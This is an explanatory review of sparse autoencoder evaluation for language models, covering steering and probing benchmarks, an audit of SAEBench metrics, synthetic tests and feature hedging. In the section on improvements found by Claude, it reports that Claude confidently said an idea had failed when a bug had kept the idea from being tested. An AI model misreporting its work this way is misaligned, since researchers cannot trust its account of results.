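Researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler methods on another practical task, steering, which means changing a model's activations as it generates text so that its output includes a chosen concept. To steer with an SAE, a researcher adds a multiple of one latent's direction to the activation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each.

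They sampled 500 concepts per layer from the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, the steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question.

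Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. The table shows averages over the two models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the mean activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
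| SAE latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting easily outperformed the other methods at steering, which is unsurprising because these models have had extensive training in following instructions. The difference in means also outperformed the SAE, but both scored low. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering.

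The two SAE rows differ in how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. In the first, they relied on the automatic label. In the second, they picked the latent that best detected the concept in the other methods' training examples. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAE's failure at detection came from poor labels, but steering didn't improve at all. They acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual words instead of broader ideas, and that this explains at least part of the SAE's poor performance.

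Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, report that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output closes most of the gap. They found that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor predictor of how well it steers. This fits the second SAE row, for which Wu and colleagues had selected latents by their response to inputs.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) claim a larger recovery. They state in the title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and they report scores close to the LoRA score. They kept the AxBench scoring method but changed much of the rest of the setup.

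| Part of the setup | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layers | Gemma-2-2B, layers 10 and 20; Gemma-2-9B, layers 20 and 31 | Gemma-2-9B, layers 17 and 32 |
| Concepts | Random sample of automatic labels | Tags that users gave to Stack Exchange posts |
| Choice of latents | The latent that has the sampled label | The 50 best matches between a latent and a tag in each forum |
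| Steering strength | Best of 14 values for each concept, chosen on 5 instructions | Best of 20 values for each latent, chosen on 15 instructions |
| Baselines | All run on the sampled concepts | Prompting run again; LoRA and others taken from AxBench |

To match latents with tags, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active. They predicted that the tag applied if the share passed a threshold, and scored the predictions with a version of F1 that heavily penalizes false positives. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with a low estimated effect on the model's output. From an SAE with about 131,000 latents, they kept only the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each of 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

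Some of the other changes probably matter little. Jørgensen and Hansen set a latent to a fixed value $\alpha$ instead of adding $\alpha$ times its direction. Because they also add back the SAE's reconstruction error, the steered activation is

$$a + (\alpha - f_j)\,d_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the latent's current value and $d_j$ its direction. If the latent is inactive, as it usually is, $f_j$ is zero and the two methods are identical. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that Wu and colleagues used the same strength for every latent, but the AxBench paper states that its authors chose the strength separately for each concept.

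A control experiment suggests that the gain came from the choice of latents and concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen applied their own steering procedure to 100 random latents with the latents' automatic labels, the scores stayed about as low as in AxBench. The latents their method selected did better than random ones even with the original automatic labels, so the new labels explain only part of the gain, and some latents are better for steering. The L0 of the SAE made little difference, and filtering for effect on output helped only modestly.

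This last result is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' claim that inputs reveal little about steering. The difference may be because Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the concept as well as the latent. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each concept they had sampled, even if none fitted it well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could search thousands of latents and many tags and keep only the few pairs that fitted best.

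Their selection also makes the comparison with LoRA unreliable, because LoRA's score comes from the AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the AxBench ones, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is easier for the model to understand, and LoRA might have improved too. Prompting is the only competing method that Jørgensen and Hansen ran on their own concepts, and it still beat the SAE. The SAE came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, which is good evidence that the selected latents have the effects their labels describe. It was further behind on the overall score, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model.

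The two papers therefore answer different practical questions. AxBench is closer to the situation of someone who needs the model to write about a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but that is little help if none of them represents the concept that person needs.

Later work suggests that neither paper has settled how best to steer with an SAE. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the strength a latent needs depends partly on how closely other latents' directions crowd its own, with a rank correlation of up to about 0.55 in magnitude. On Qwen3-8B, however, crowding predicted whether a latent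 could steer the model at all but not how much strength it needed.

### What a task result leaves unexplained

The score alone doesn't show why an SAE lost to a baseline. The SAE may lack a latent for the concept, or its latent may miss many cases. The language model may not represent the concept as a single feature, which seems likely for "ran on the front page". Or the baseline may already be so good that even a perfect SAE couldn't beat it. These explanations call for different responses, and only the first two are failures of the SAE.

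Kantamneni and colleagues examined one failure on a dataset where the task is to detect the phrase "living room". One latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the test texts into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels attributed this to the SAE's training data, which were mostly English. If they are right, the failure may reflect those data more than a general weakness of SAEs. The team also tried removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, far less than the shift had lowered it.

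One commenter on *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* doubted that even an ideal SAE, with one exact latent for every feature, would win such a test, though it would still be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers. Kantamneni and colleagues accept in their paper that the true features might give a probe only a small advantage. They suggest repeating the study on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the features. Without such a check, nobody knows what score a perfect SAE would get on the 113 datasets. Researchers have since turned these datasets into a metric called sae-probes.

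Another commenter objected to using one layer for every dataset. A concept might be a single clean feature at layer 12 but be spread across many weak ones at layer 20. Logistic regression can combine many weak features, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't, so the fixed layer favors the baseline. The team had picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there. Someone who replied agreed in principle but predicted that the effect would be small.

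### The reply from those who use SAEs for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all concern tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, then tries to detect it (probing) or make the model write about it (steering). They think SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, since labels, examples and prompts already work well for a concept somebody has named.

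Suppose a news site wants to know what makes readers click on a headline. A probe can test one idea, such as whether the headline asks a question, but someone has to think of that idea first. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which predict clicks. Peng and colleagues cite published work of this kind on headlines and US congressional speeches. They also cite research on which concepts a language model represents while doing addition or after writing the first line of a poem.

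The probing study gives this argument mixed support. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered the final periods and mislabeled sentences without being told to look for them, and ordinary probes could make the same discoveries. But both datasets came with labels, which a probe needs, and each probe yields only one direction. Kantamneni and Engels think their baseline might miss a misleading clue that ranked only second or third in importance. They also found the SAE considerably easier to use, because public tools already describe its latents. They now regard this kind of work as the best current case for SAEs, and suggest that a test with a short time limit might show an advantage for them.

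One commenter on the post concedes that the probing results matter little if discovery is the only goal. The commenter still considers them bad news, because an SAE that captures a model's own concepts but not the ones people care about is much less useful in practice.

Discovery also has two aims that need different evidence. A latent can help explain clicks on headlines if it suggests a property that predicts clicks on new headlines, even if the language model doesn't use that property or an SAE trained from another seed would have suggested a different one. To explain how the model works, researchers need to know both whether the model uses the property and whether other SAEs would find it. An SAE can have easily described latents even when the underlying network is random, and two SAEs trained on the same activations share only some of their latents. A researcher who finds no sign of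 deception in an SAE therefore can't conclude that the model has no feature for it.

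## Whether synthetic and real tests agree

A synthetic test is useful to the extent that its results also hold for language models. Researchers can check this by applying the same metric to SAEs trained on synthetic and on real activations. They can also train the same SAE designs on both and see whether the same designs do well.

In his audit of SAEBench in May 2026, Chanin took the first approach. He set five conditions for a good metric:

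- It ranks SAEs by how well they recover the true features, where these are known.
- It rises as an SAE trains.
- It gives nearly the same score when a researcher repeats it on the same SAE with a new random seed.
- It separates different SAEs by more than its own noise.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

Only the first condition requires synthetic activations. Chanin tested the others mainly on SAEs for language models.

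### The metrics in the audit

Karvonen and colleagues originally included eight metrics in SAEBench, and its developers later added a ninth. Chanin examined six of them, leaving out those that test for one specific fault, such as absorption, and one that requires a chat model.

Two of the six are versions of sparse probing, which predicts a label from only $k$ latents. The original version uses five datasets, with labels such as a text's language or a person's profession. The newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study and chooses the strength of the regression's L1 penalty by cross-validation.

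Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether a researcher can use an SAE to remove an unwanted concept from a probe:

1. Choose a target concept, such as profession, and an unwanted one, such as gender.
2. Train a probe for the target on texts where the two always go together, for example where every doctor is male and every nurse is female. The probe can then succeed by using either concept.
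3. Find the $N$ latents whose average activity differs most between male and female examples, and set them to zero.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on balanced texts, where gender no longer predicts profession.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the deletion restores:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after deletion}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced texts. If the biased probe scores 0.70, the unbiased one 0.90, and the deletion raises the biased probe to 0.75, SCR is 0.25.

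Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE keeps similar concepts apart:

1. Take four professions and train a separate probe for each.
2. For one profession, find the $N$ latents whose deletion does the most damage to its probe.
3. Delete those latents and measure how much accuracy each of the four probes loses.
4. Subtract the average loss of the other three probes from the loss of the chosen one, and average the result over the professions.

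If the chosen probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the score for that profession is 0.17. SCR and TPP usually use $N = 10$, but SAEBench reports results for up to 500 deletions.

The remaining two metrics are automated interpretation, for which SAEBench samples 1,000 latents, and RAVEL, the test of causal editing.

### Rebuilding three metrics on synthetic data

Automated interpretation needs text to describe, and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so neither works on synthetic activations. Chanin rebuilt the other tests on SynthSAEBench, whose features form trees and overlap with one another. He trained 35 SAEs on it, each with the recommended 4,096 latents, using five architectures at seven values of L0.

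The sparse probing test has 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some check whether a single feature is active, and others check a combination of two or three, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The combinations imitate concepts that a language model might not store as one feature. For example, "the letter L" might be present when either a capital-L feature or a lowercase-l feature is active.

For TPP, he replaced the four professions with 60 groups of four sibling features from the lowest level of a tree, which never occur together. For SCR, he chose a target feature and an unwanted feature from different trees, so that each could occur with or without the other. This produced 9 to 12 usable pairs in each of three rounds.

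For probing and TPP, Chanin also wrote tasks about rarer features that the SAEs probably had no latents for. He used these tasks as a control, because a high score on them doesn't necessarily mean that an SAE is good.

The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 35 SAEs agreed with their rankings by MCC and by F1, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Metric | Setting | Agreement with MCC | Agreement with F1 |
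|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | $k = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | $k = 16$ | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | $k = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | $k = 16$ | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR | 10 deletions | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| | 100 deletions | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| | 500 deletions | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 deletions | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 100 deletions | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| | 500 deletions | 0.60 | −0.49 |

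Sparse probing results agree best with MCC. They agree less with F1, probably because the regression sets its own threshold for each latent. Weak activations when a feature is absent lower a latent's precision and therefore its F1, but the regression can set its threshold above them. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, so sparse probing could barely distinguish the SAEs, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

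SCR's ranking of SAEs reverses as more latents are deleted, and even at 10 deletions, Chanin's artificially perfect SAE scores below 11 of the trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so further deletions remove unrelated features that the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the concept over dozens of latents gains more from the extra deletions and can score higher.

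At its usual setting, TPP has no relation to MCC. It agrees better with MCC on the control tasks (0.42 with 10 deletions and 0.75 with 100). This suggests that TPP responds to how the SAEs mix rare features into their latents.

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it follows either MCC or F1. This rule is lenient because the two measures can conflict. In most of the architectures, F1 falls as L0 rises, while MCC stays flat or rises slightly. A metric that simply gave higher scores when more latents were active could therefore agree with MCC and disagree with F1. TPP shows this pattern at 100 and 500 deletions. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 would remove this ambiguity.

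### How much depends on one synthetic model

To see whether these results were specific to SynthSAEBench, Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of it. One halved the firing rates of all features, another raised them by half, and the third made the strengths of active features 2.5 times as variable. Among trained SAEs, the agreement between SCR at 10 deletions and MCC was 0.30 with halved rates, −0.10 with raised rates and 0.90 with more variable strengths.

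Chanin considers this range too large to be chance. But each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, and a rank correlation among five items is very imprecise. If two rankings agree perfectly, moving one SAE from first to last in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0. Chanin acknowledges in his limitations section that the range includes noise from the choice of tasks. The results suggest that SCR may be unreliable on some synthetic models, but they don't show which property of the data is responsible.

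When Chanin included the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, TPP at 10 deletions agreed with MCC much more closely on the variants (0.65 to 0.77) than on the original model (0.18). The panels are small, and the damaged SAEs make agreement easier because almost any metric should rank them low. Still, a researcher who had started with one of the variants might have concluded that TPP works.

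### The same metrics on language models

For the real-model part of the audit, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2b for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction accuracy, automated interpretation, the main RAVEL score and both versions of sparse probing rose steadily, but SCR and TPP often fell.

For SCR, the real and synthetic results largely agree. With 50 or more deletions, the score fell during training for all four SAEs, and on synthetic data better SAEs scored lower. With 10 deletions, the score still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.033 and 0.065 per billion tokens, although its agreement with MCC on synthetic data was 0.65.

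For TPP, the synthetic and real tests favor opposite settings. With 10 deletions, the score had no relation to MCC on synthetic data but rose during training for all four real SAEs. With 500 deletions, it followed MCC fairly well on synthetic data but fell during training for all four. Chanin recommends against using TPP at all, but each setting fails only one of the two tests, so the case against TPP is weaker than the case against SCR with many deletions.

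The tests also differ in how much of the dictionary they delete, since 500 latents make up 12% of a synthetic SAE's dictionary but only 1.5% of the 32,768 latents in each of these real SAEs. Deleting the same share from both, instead of the same number, might change the comparison.

The training test also has a weakness, because it relies on SAEs improving in every respect as they train. Reconstruction does improve, but an SAE could achieve this by mixing features, which would make its concepts harder to separate. A falling TPP score might then be accurate. Researchers could check this by saving snapshots of SAEs during training on synthetic activations and comparing TPP with MCC at each snapshot.

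### Noise and close comparisons

Some faults in a metric are easier to find on real data. Chanin scored one published SAE for Gemma-2-2b five times with different random seeds. On sae-probes with $k = 5$, the average score was 0.800 and the standard deviation was 0.002. On TPP with 10 deletions, the average was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010, which is 39% of the average. SCR and TPP each use only two datasets, which probably contributes to their noise. A synthetic generator can supply as many tasks as needed, so a synthetic test can make a metric look more precise than it is in normal use.

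Chanin turns these standard deviations into a rule for comparing two SAEs. If each gets one evaluation, and $s$ is the estimated standard deviation of a score, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ comes from only five runs, he uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold of

$$2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For SCR with 10 deletions, the threshold is 0.031, about a sixth of the SAE's score of 0.174. The rule accounts only for noise in the evaluation, but two SAEs of the same design can also differ because of their training seeds.

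That second source of noise matters when the designs are similar. Chanin compared four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE, training each from three seeds, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction or how many latents were alive. The other three were sae-probes with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and the main RAVEL score.

The metrics also agreed less with one another when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 among very different SAEs but 0.08 among close variants, where sparse probing with one latent even tended to disagree with sparse probing with ten. The synthetic SAEs covered a wide range of quality, so the high agreement between sparse probing and MCC doesn't show that sparse probing can be used to choose between two similar designs, as most research on SAE architectures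 requires.

### A shuffled decoder

Chanin also took a published Gemma-2-2b SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent still activated on the same inputs but wrote another latent's direction. The shuffled SAE can't reconstruct activations. The table compares it with the original and with a random-weight SAE with the same L0.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
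|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents are active, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change their scores. RAVEL, SCR and TPP change latents and measure the effect, which depends on the latents' decoder directions, so shuffling lowers their scores to about the level of random weights. Chanin describes all three drops as well outside the noise, but this is doubtful for TPP, because its score before shuffling was 0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.029.

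The same fault would appear on synthetic data, though not in every measure of recovery. MCC would not change, because it compares the whole set of decoder directions with the true features and ignores which encoder each direction belongs to. F1, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate it for SynthSAEBench, would fall sharply, because they use a latent's decoder direction to decide which feature it should detect, and after shuffling that direction would usually match the wrong feature.

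Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric, but it can't detect a bad decoder. SCR and TPP can, but they fail other tests. RAVEL is the best remaining option, but it has no synthetic version, so researchers can't check whether its scores track the recovery of true features. A bad decoder matters most for steering, which uses the latent's direction.

### Matching Pursuit SAEs

Chanin had compared SAE architectures on a real model before SynthSAEBench existed. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), he trained Matching Pursuit SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens of text. For comparison, he trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same data at the same two L0 values, about 85 and 265.

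A Matching Pursuit SAE needs as much computation to pick each latent as an ordinary SAE needs to encode the whole activation. Without a limit on the number of picks, training could take more than 100 hours on one GPU, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Chanin capped the picks at 300 or 400, which cut the time to about a day. He also trained a version that makes exactly 85 picks for every token, which was more than three times as fast to train and reconstructed slightly better.

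The results resemble those on synthetic data:

| Measure | Gemma-2-2b | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Matching Pursuit best, Matryoshka worst | Matching Pursuit best, Matryoshka near the bottom |
| Detecting concepts or features | Matching Pursuit worst in sparse probing, with $k = 1$ and $k = 16$ | Matching Pursuit worst in F1 |
| Absorption | Matching Pursuit worst, Matryoshka best | Not part of the main comparison |

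The absorption result surprised Chanin, who had expected less absorption because the Matching Pursuit SAE was designed to handle hierarchies of concepts. He suggests that its more flexible encoder makes absorption easier, and that absorption helps reconstruction.

On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced the good reconstruction to overlap between feature directions, which they could vary. Nobody can vary the overlap this way inside Gemma-2-2b, so the synthetic experiment provides evidence that the real one couldn't. But the two explanations are compatible, and neither set of experiments shows how much each contributes in a language model.

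The agreement on Matching Pursuit SAEs is the best evidence that a ranking on SynthSAEBench can match one on a language model, but Chanin says the language model comparison is not rigorous, and it covers only one layer of one model. He could not run SCR or TPP on the Matching Pursuit SAEs because both metrics require encoding many activations, which was too slow.

### SAE improvements found by Claude

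A stronger test would be to improve an SAE on synthetic data and then see whether it also improves on a language model. Chanin attempted this in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the experiment in which Claude raised the best F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97. Five changes to a Matryoshka SAE produced the gains:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Allow more active latents early in training, then reduce the number steadily | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
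| Stop most of the nested dictionaries from influencing one another's training | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from him |
| Correct the encoder's first estimate | Claude, from a 2010 paper on sparse coding |
| Give slightly more weight to activations with large errors | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Reorder latents by how often they are active, so that common ones stay in the smallest dictionary | Chanin |

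The third change impressed Chanin most. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents' values $p$ at once, so overlapping features can inflate them. The new encoder selects the largest values, reconstructs the activation as $\hat{a}$, and uses the error to adjust the values before selecting again:

$$p' = p + \eta\, W_{\text{enc}}(a - \hat{a}).$$

If the SAE has counted part of the activation twice, the error points the other way and lowers the values that caused this. One correction with $\eta = 0.3$ worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which also encodes in several steps, likewise reconstructs activations well but recovers the true features poorly.

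Chanin found no clear improvement on language models, where SAEBench scores often moved in opposite directions, such as TPP rising while SCR fell. He estimated that properly testing a single change could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing, because it requires several seeds and several values of L0.

In his later audit, he advises against both TPP and SCR, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether the new SAE is better. A small improvement could also have gone unnoticed. The encoder's apparent breakdown at $\eta = 0.3$ is more informative because it suggests that at least one setting tuned on the synthetic model was wrong for a real one. The audit covers the older architectures and does not test Claude's version.

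Chanin suspected that the changes were over-optimized for one synthetic model and warned readers not to adopt all of them yet. A commenter who had worked on an automated search for better probes reported that a large early gain in that search came from chance, and recommended keeping a separate evaluation that the search never uses. For SynthSAEBench, that evaluation would need more than new samples from the same generator. New samples would show whether an SAE had memorized its training data, but not whether its settings suit only this generator's firing rates, trees and overlap. Another commenter suggested varying those properties and checking whether the best settings stay the same. A third proposed having a second copy of Claude search for synthetic models on which the new SAE fails.

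Chanin also found errors in Claude's research. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. Claude also tended to keep refining its first successes instead of trying something different.

### A predicted threshold and its test on real SAEs

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for when an SAE should merge related concepts, confirmed it on synthetic data, and then tested it on a language model.

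Zhang and colleagues call this merging absorption, but most of the literature uses the word differently. In their sense, a family such as apple, banana and pear is absorbed when the SAE represents all three with a single "fruit" latent, so the specific concepts disappear. Absorption usually means that a specific latent activates in place of the general one, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't predict this.

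Suppose "fruit" has a unit-length direction $v$, and each fruit $i$ has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The unit-length vectors $r_i$ are at right angles to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how much the individual fruits differ. If $k$ fruits from a set $S$ are present, the activation is

$$a = kv + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i.$$

The SAE pays for its squared reconstruction error, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. With a separate latent for each fruit, it reconstructs the activation exactly and pays $\lambda k$. With only a "fruit" latent at strength $k$, it pays $\lambda$ for that latent and $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing details. The single latent is at least as cheap when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, which means

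$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 when two fruits are present and about 0.31 when five are, so merging becomes worthwhile at a lower penalty when more members of the family occur together. If only one fruit is ever present, merging is never worthwhile, because it saves no latents and loses detail. The theorem therefore doesn't predict merging in SynthSAEBench, where siblings never occur together.

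In synthetic tests of 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$, the point at which merging became the better strategy for half of the samples was always within 5.3% of the formula's prediction. But these tests compared only the two strategies used to derive the formula, so they mainly show that it still works when the number of active children varies. Training SAEs is a harder test because they can learn other strategies. TopK SAEs switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 combinations. The four exceptions were all families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for some of the children's distinctive parts.

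Zhang and colleagues preregistered their first test on the language model. They took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word relations, and ran the words through Pythia-160m and a published TopK SAE for its layer 6. They counted a family as more absorbed when more of its words had the same most active latent. Families with a lower predicted threshold should be more absorbed, so the correlation between threshold and absorption should be negative. They set −0.6 as the standard for success but found +0.41.

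The researchers trace much of this failure to family size. In a small family, a larger share of the words have the same top latent by chance, and once the researchers subtracted this effect, the correlation was near zero. The test also departed from the theorem by using the total number of children instead of the number present at once, and by giving the SAE one child at a time. Further preregistered tests, on different activations from Pythia-160m and on the larger Pythia-410m, gave correlations of +0.12 and +0.49. The researchers conclude that their first measure failed, but that a better one might still support the theory.

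They then developed a new measure. It takes the similarity between a family's shared direction and the SAE's decoder directions, and subtracts the average similarity for the children. After choosing the details on the original families, they fixed the procedure and applied it to new ones. With family size taken into account, the correlations had the predicted sign:

| Layer of Pythia-160m | Original families | New families |
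|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 |

When they replaced the true siblings with words from other families, none of 500 random replacements gave a result as strong.

The success on new families shows that the researchers had not merely fitted their measure to the first 50. It does not show that the threshold itself carries over, because the measure tests only whether families come in the predicted order, and the published SAE fixes the number of active latents instead of using the formula's penalty $\lambda$. The measure also varies by layer. At layer 6 the shared direction is the family's average, and at layer 11 it is the main direction in which the family's activations vary. Using the average at layer 11 gave a result that random siblings could match. The signal was weaker at layer 9 and did not appear at layer 3.

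The correlation may also come partly from the activations rather than from what the SAE has learned, because Zhang and colleagues estimate both the predicted threshold and the directions in their measure from the model's activations. Repeating the calculation with a random decoder, as Korznikov and colleagues did for other metrics, would show how much of the result depends on the SAE's training.

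A final experiment added the family directions to the model's activations at layer 6. The parent direction made the model favor the correct category word slightly more, with a median shift of 0.0523 in its output scores. Reversing the direction had the opposite effect, and random directions had almost none. But the child directions produced the same median shift as the parent direction. The experiment therefore shows that these directions affect the model's output, but it can't show whether the SAE has merged the children into their parent.

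## How the width of the autoencoder changes the result

Widening an SAE adds latents for rarer features and also changes what the other latents represent, so width matters even to someone studying a common feature. An SAE with too few latents is prone to hedging, which mixes correlated features. One with enough latents is prone to absorption, which keeps a general latent from activating when a more specific one is active, and a single pair of features can produce both errors.

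### One latent for two features

Suppose feature A is active in 40% of samples and feature B in 20%, and B is active only when A is. Each has strength 1 when active, and their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation is then (0, 0) in 60% of samples, (1, 0) in 20% and (1, 1) in 20%.

A linear autoencoder with one latent and a free bias can only produce reconstructions that lie on a line. The line with the smallest squared error passes through the mean activation and follows the direction in which the activations vary most, the first principal component. To find this direction, start with the variances and the covariance. A's variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, B's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and their covariance is 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12, which gives the matrix

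$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 0.40\lambda + 0.024 = 0$, so they are about 0.326 and 0.074. For the larger eigenvalue, the first row of $(C - \lambda I)v = 0$ gives $v_2/v_1 = (0.326 - 0.24)/0.12 \approx 0.72$. The unit vector in this direction is about (0.81, 0.58).

This direction is a mixture of A and B. It leaves 0.074 of the total variance of 0.40 unexplained, whereas a latent exactly along A would leave all of B's variance, 0.16, so the mixture gives a lower reconstruction loss. But when A occurs alone, the autoencoder reconstructs (1, 0) as about (0.70, 0.42), adding a good deal of B that isn't in the input.

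The latent still mixes the features when the autoencoder has a ReLU. The reconstructions lie on a line, so no choice of weights can give a lower reconstruction error than the principal component, and an SAE can match that error with a latent that is inactive when neither feature is present. Limiting the number of active latents doesn't separate the features either, because the mixed latent is active in the same samples as a pure latent for A would be. Without a bias, the line must pass through the origin, and the best direction moves only slightly, to (0.85, 0.53).

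The ReLU matters more if B can also occur alone. A mixed latent then activates weakly when only B is present, and with a sparsity penalty, this activation can increase the loss by more than the mixture reduces it.

### Hedging in trained SAEs

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested these effects by training L1 SAEs with one latent on two features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active in 25% of samples. The table shows how the result depended on when the second was active.

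| Relation between the features | Second active when the first is | Second active when the first isn't | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature | None needed |
| Nested | 20% | Never | The first plus some of the second | Doesn't remove the mixture |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second | Can remove the mixture |
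| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second | Doesn't remove the mixture |

In the nested case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. The covariance calculation gives the same ratio for these probabilities. In the negatively correlated case, the latent contained a negative component of the second feature. This component makes the latent activate less, so removing it would not lower the penalty.

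With two latents, the SAEs recovered both features exactly in the two correlated cases, even with a low L1 penalty. This shows that the shortage of latents caused the mixing.

In language models, the team looked for a trace that hedging should leave. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should pull the part out. The old latent's direction would then change along the direction of the new one. They took a trained SAE, added 64 latents, and trained it further alongside a copy without the additions. Their measure, the hedging degree, is

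$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of original latents and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two SAEs in latent $i$'s decoder direction. $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps the part of that difference that lies along the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. The team used decoder directions because absorption mainly changes the general latent's encoder.

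In tests of SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. L0 and layer affected it much less than width did.

The measure probably exaggerates this trend because it averages over all the original latents. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but can affect only a small part of a dictionary of 65,536. Random directions are also a weak control because the new latents point in directions along which real activations vary, so ordinary drift during training may line up better with them than with random directions. A value slightly above zero in the widest SAEs is therefore weak evidence that they hedge.

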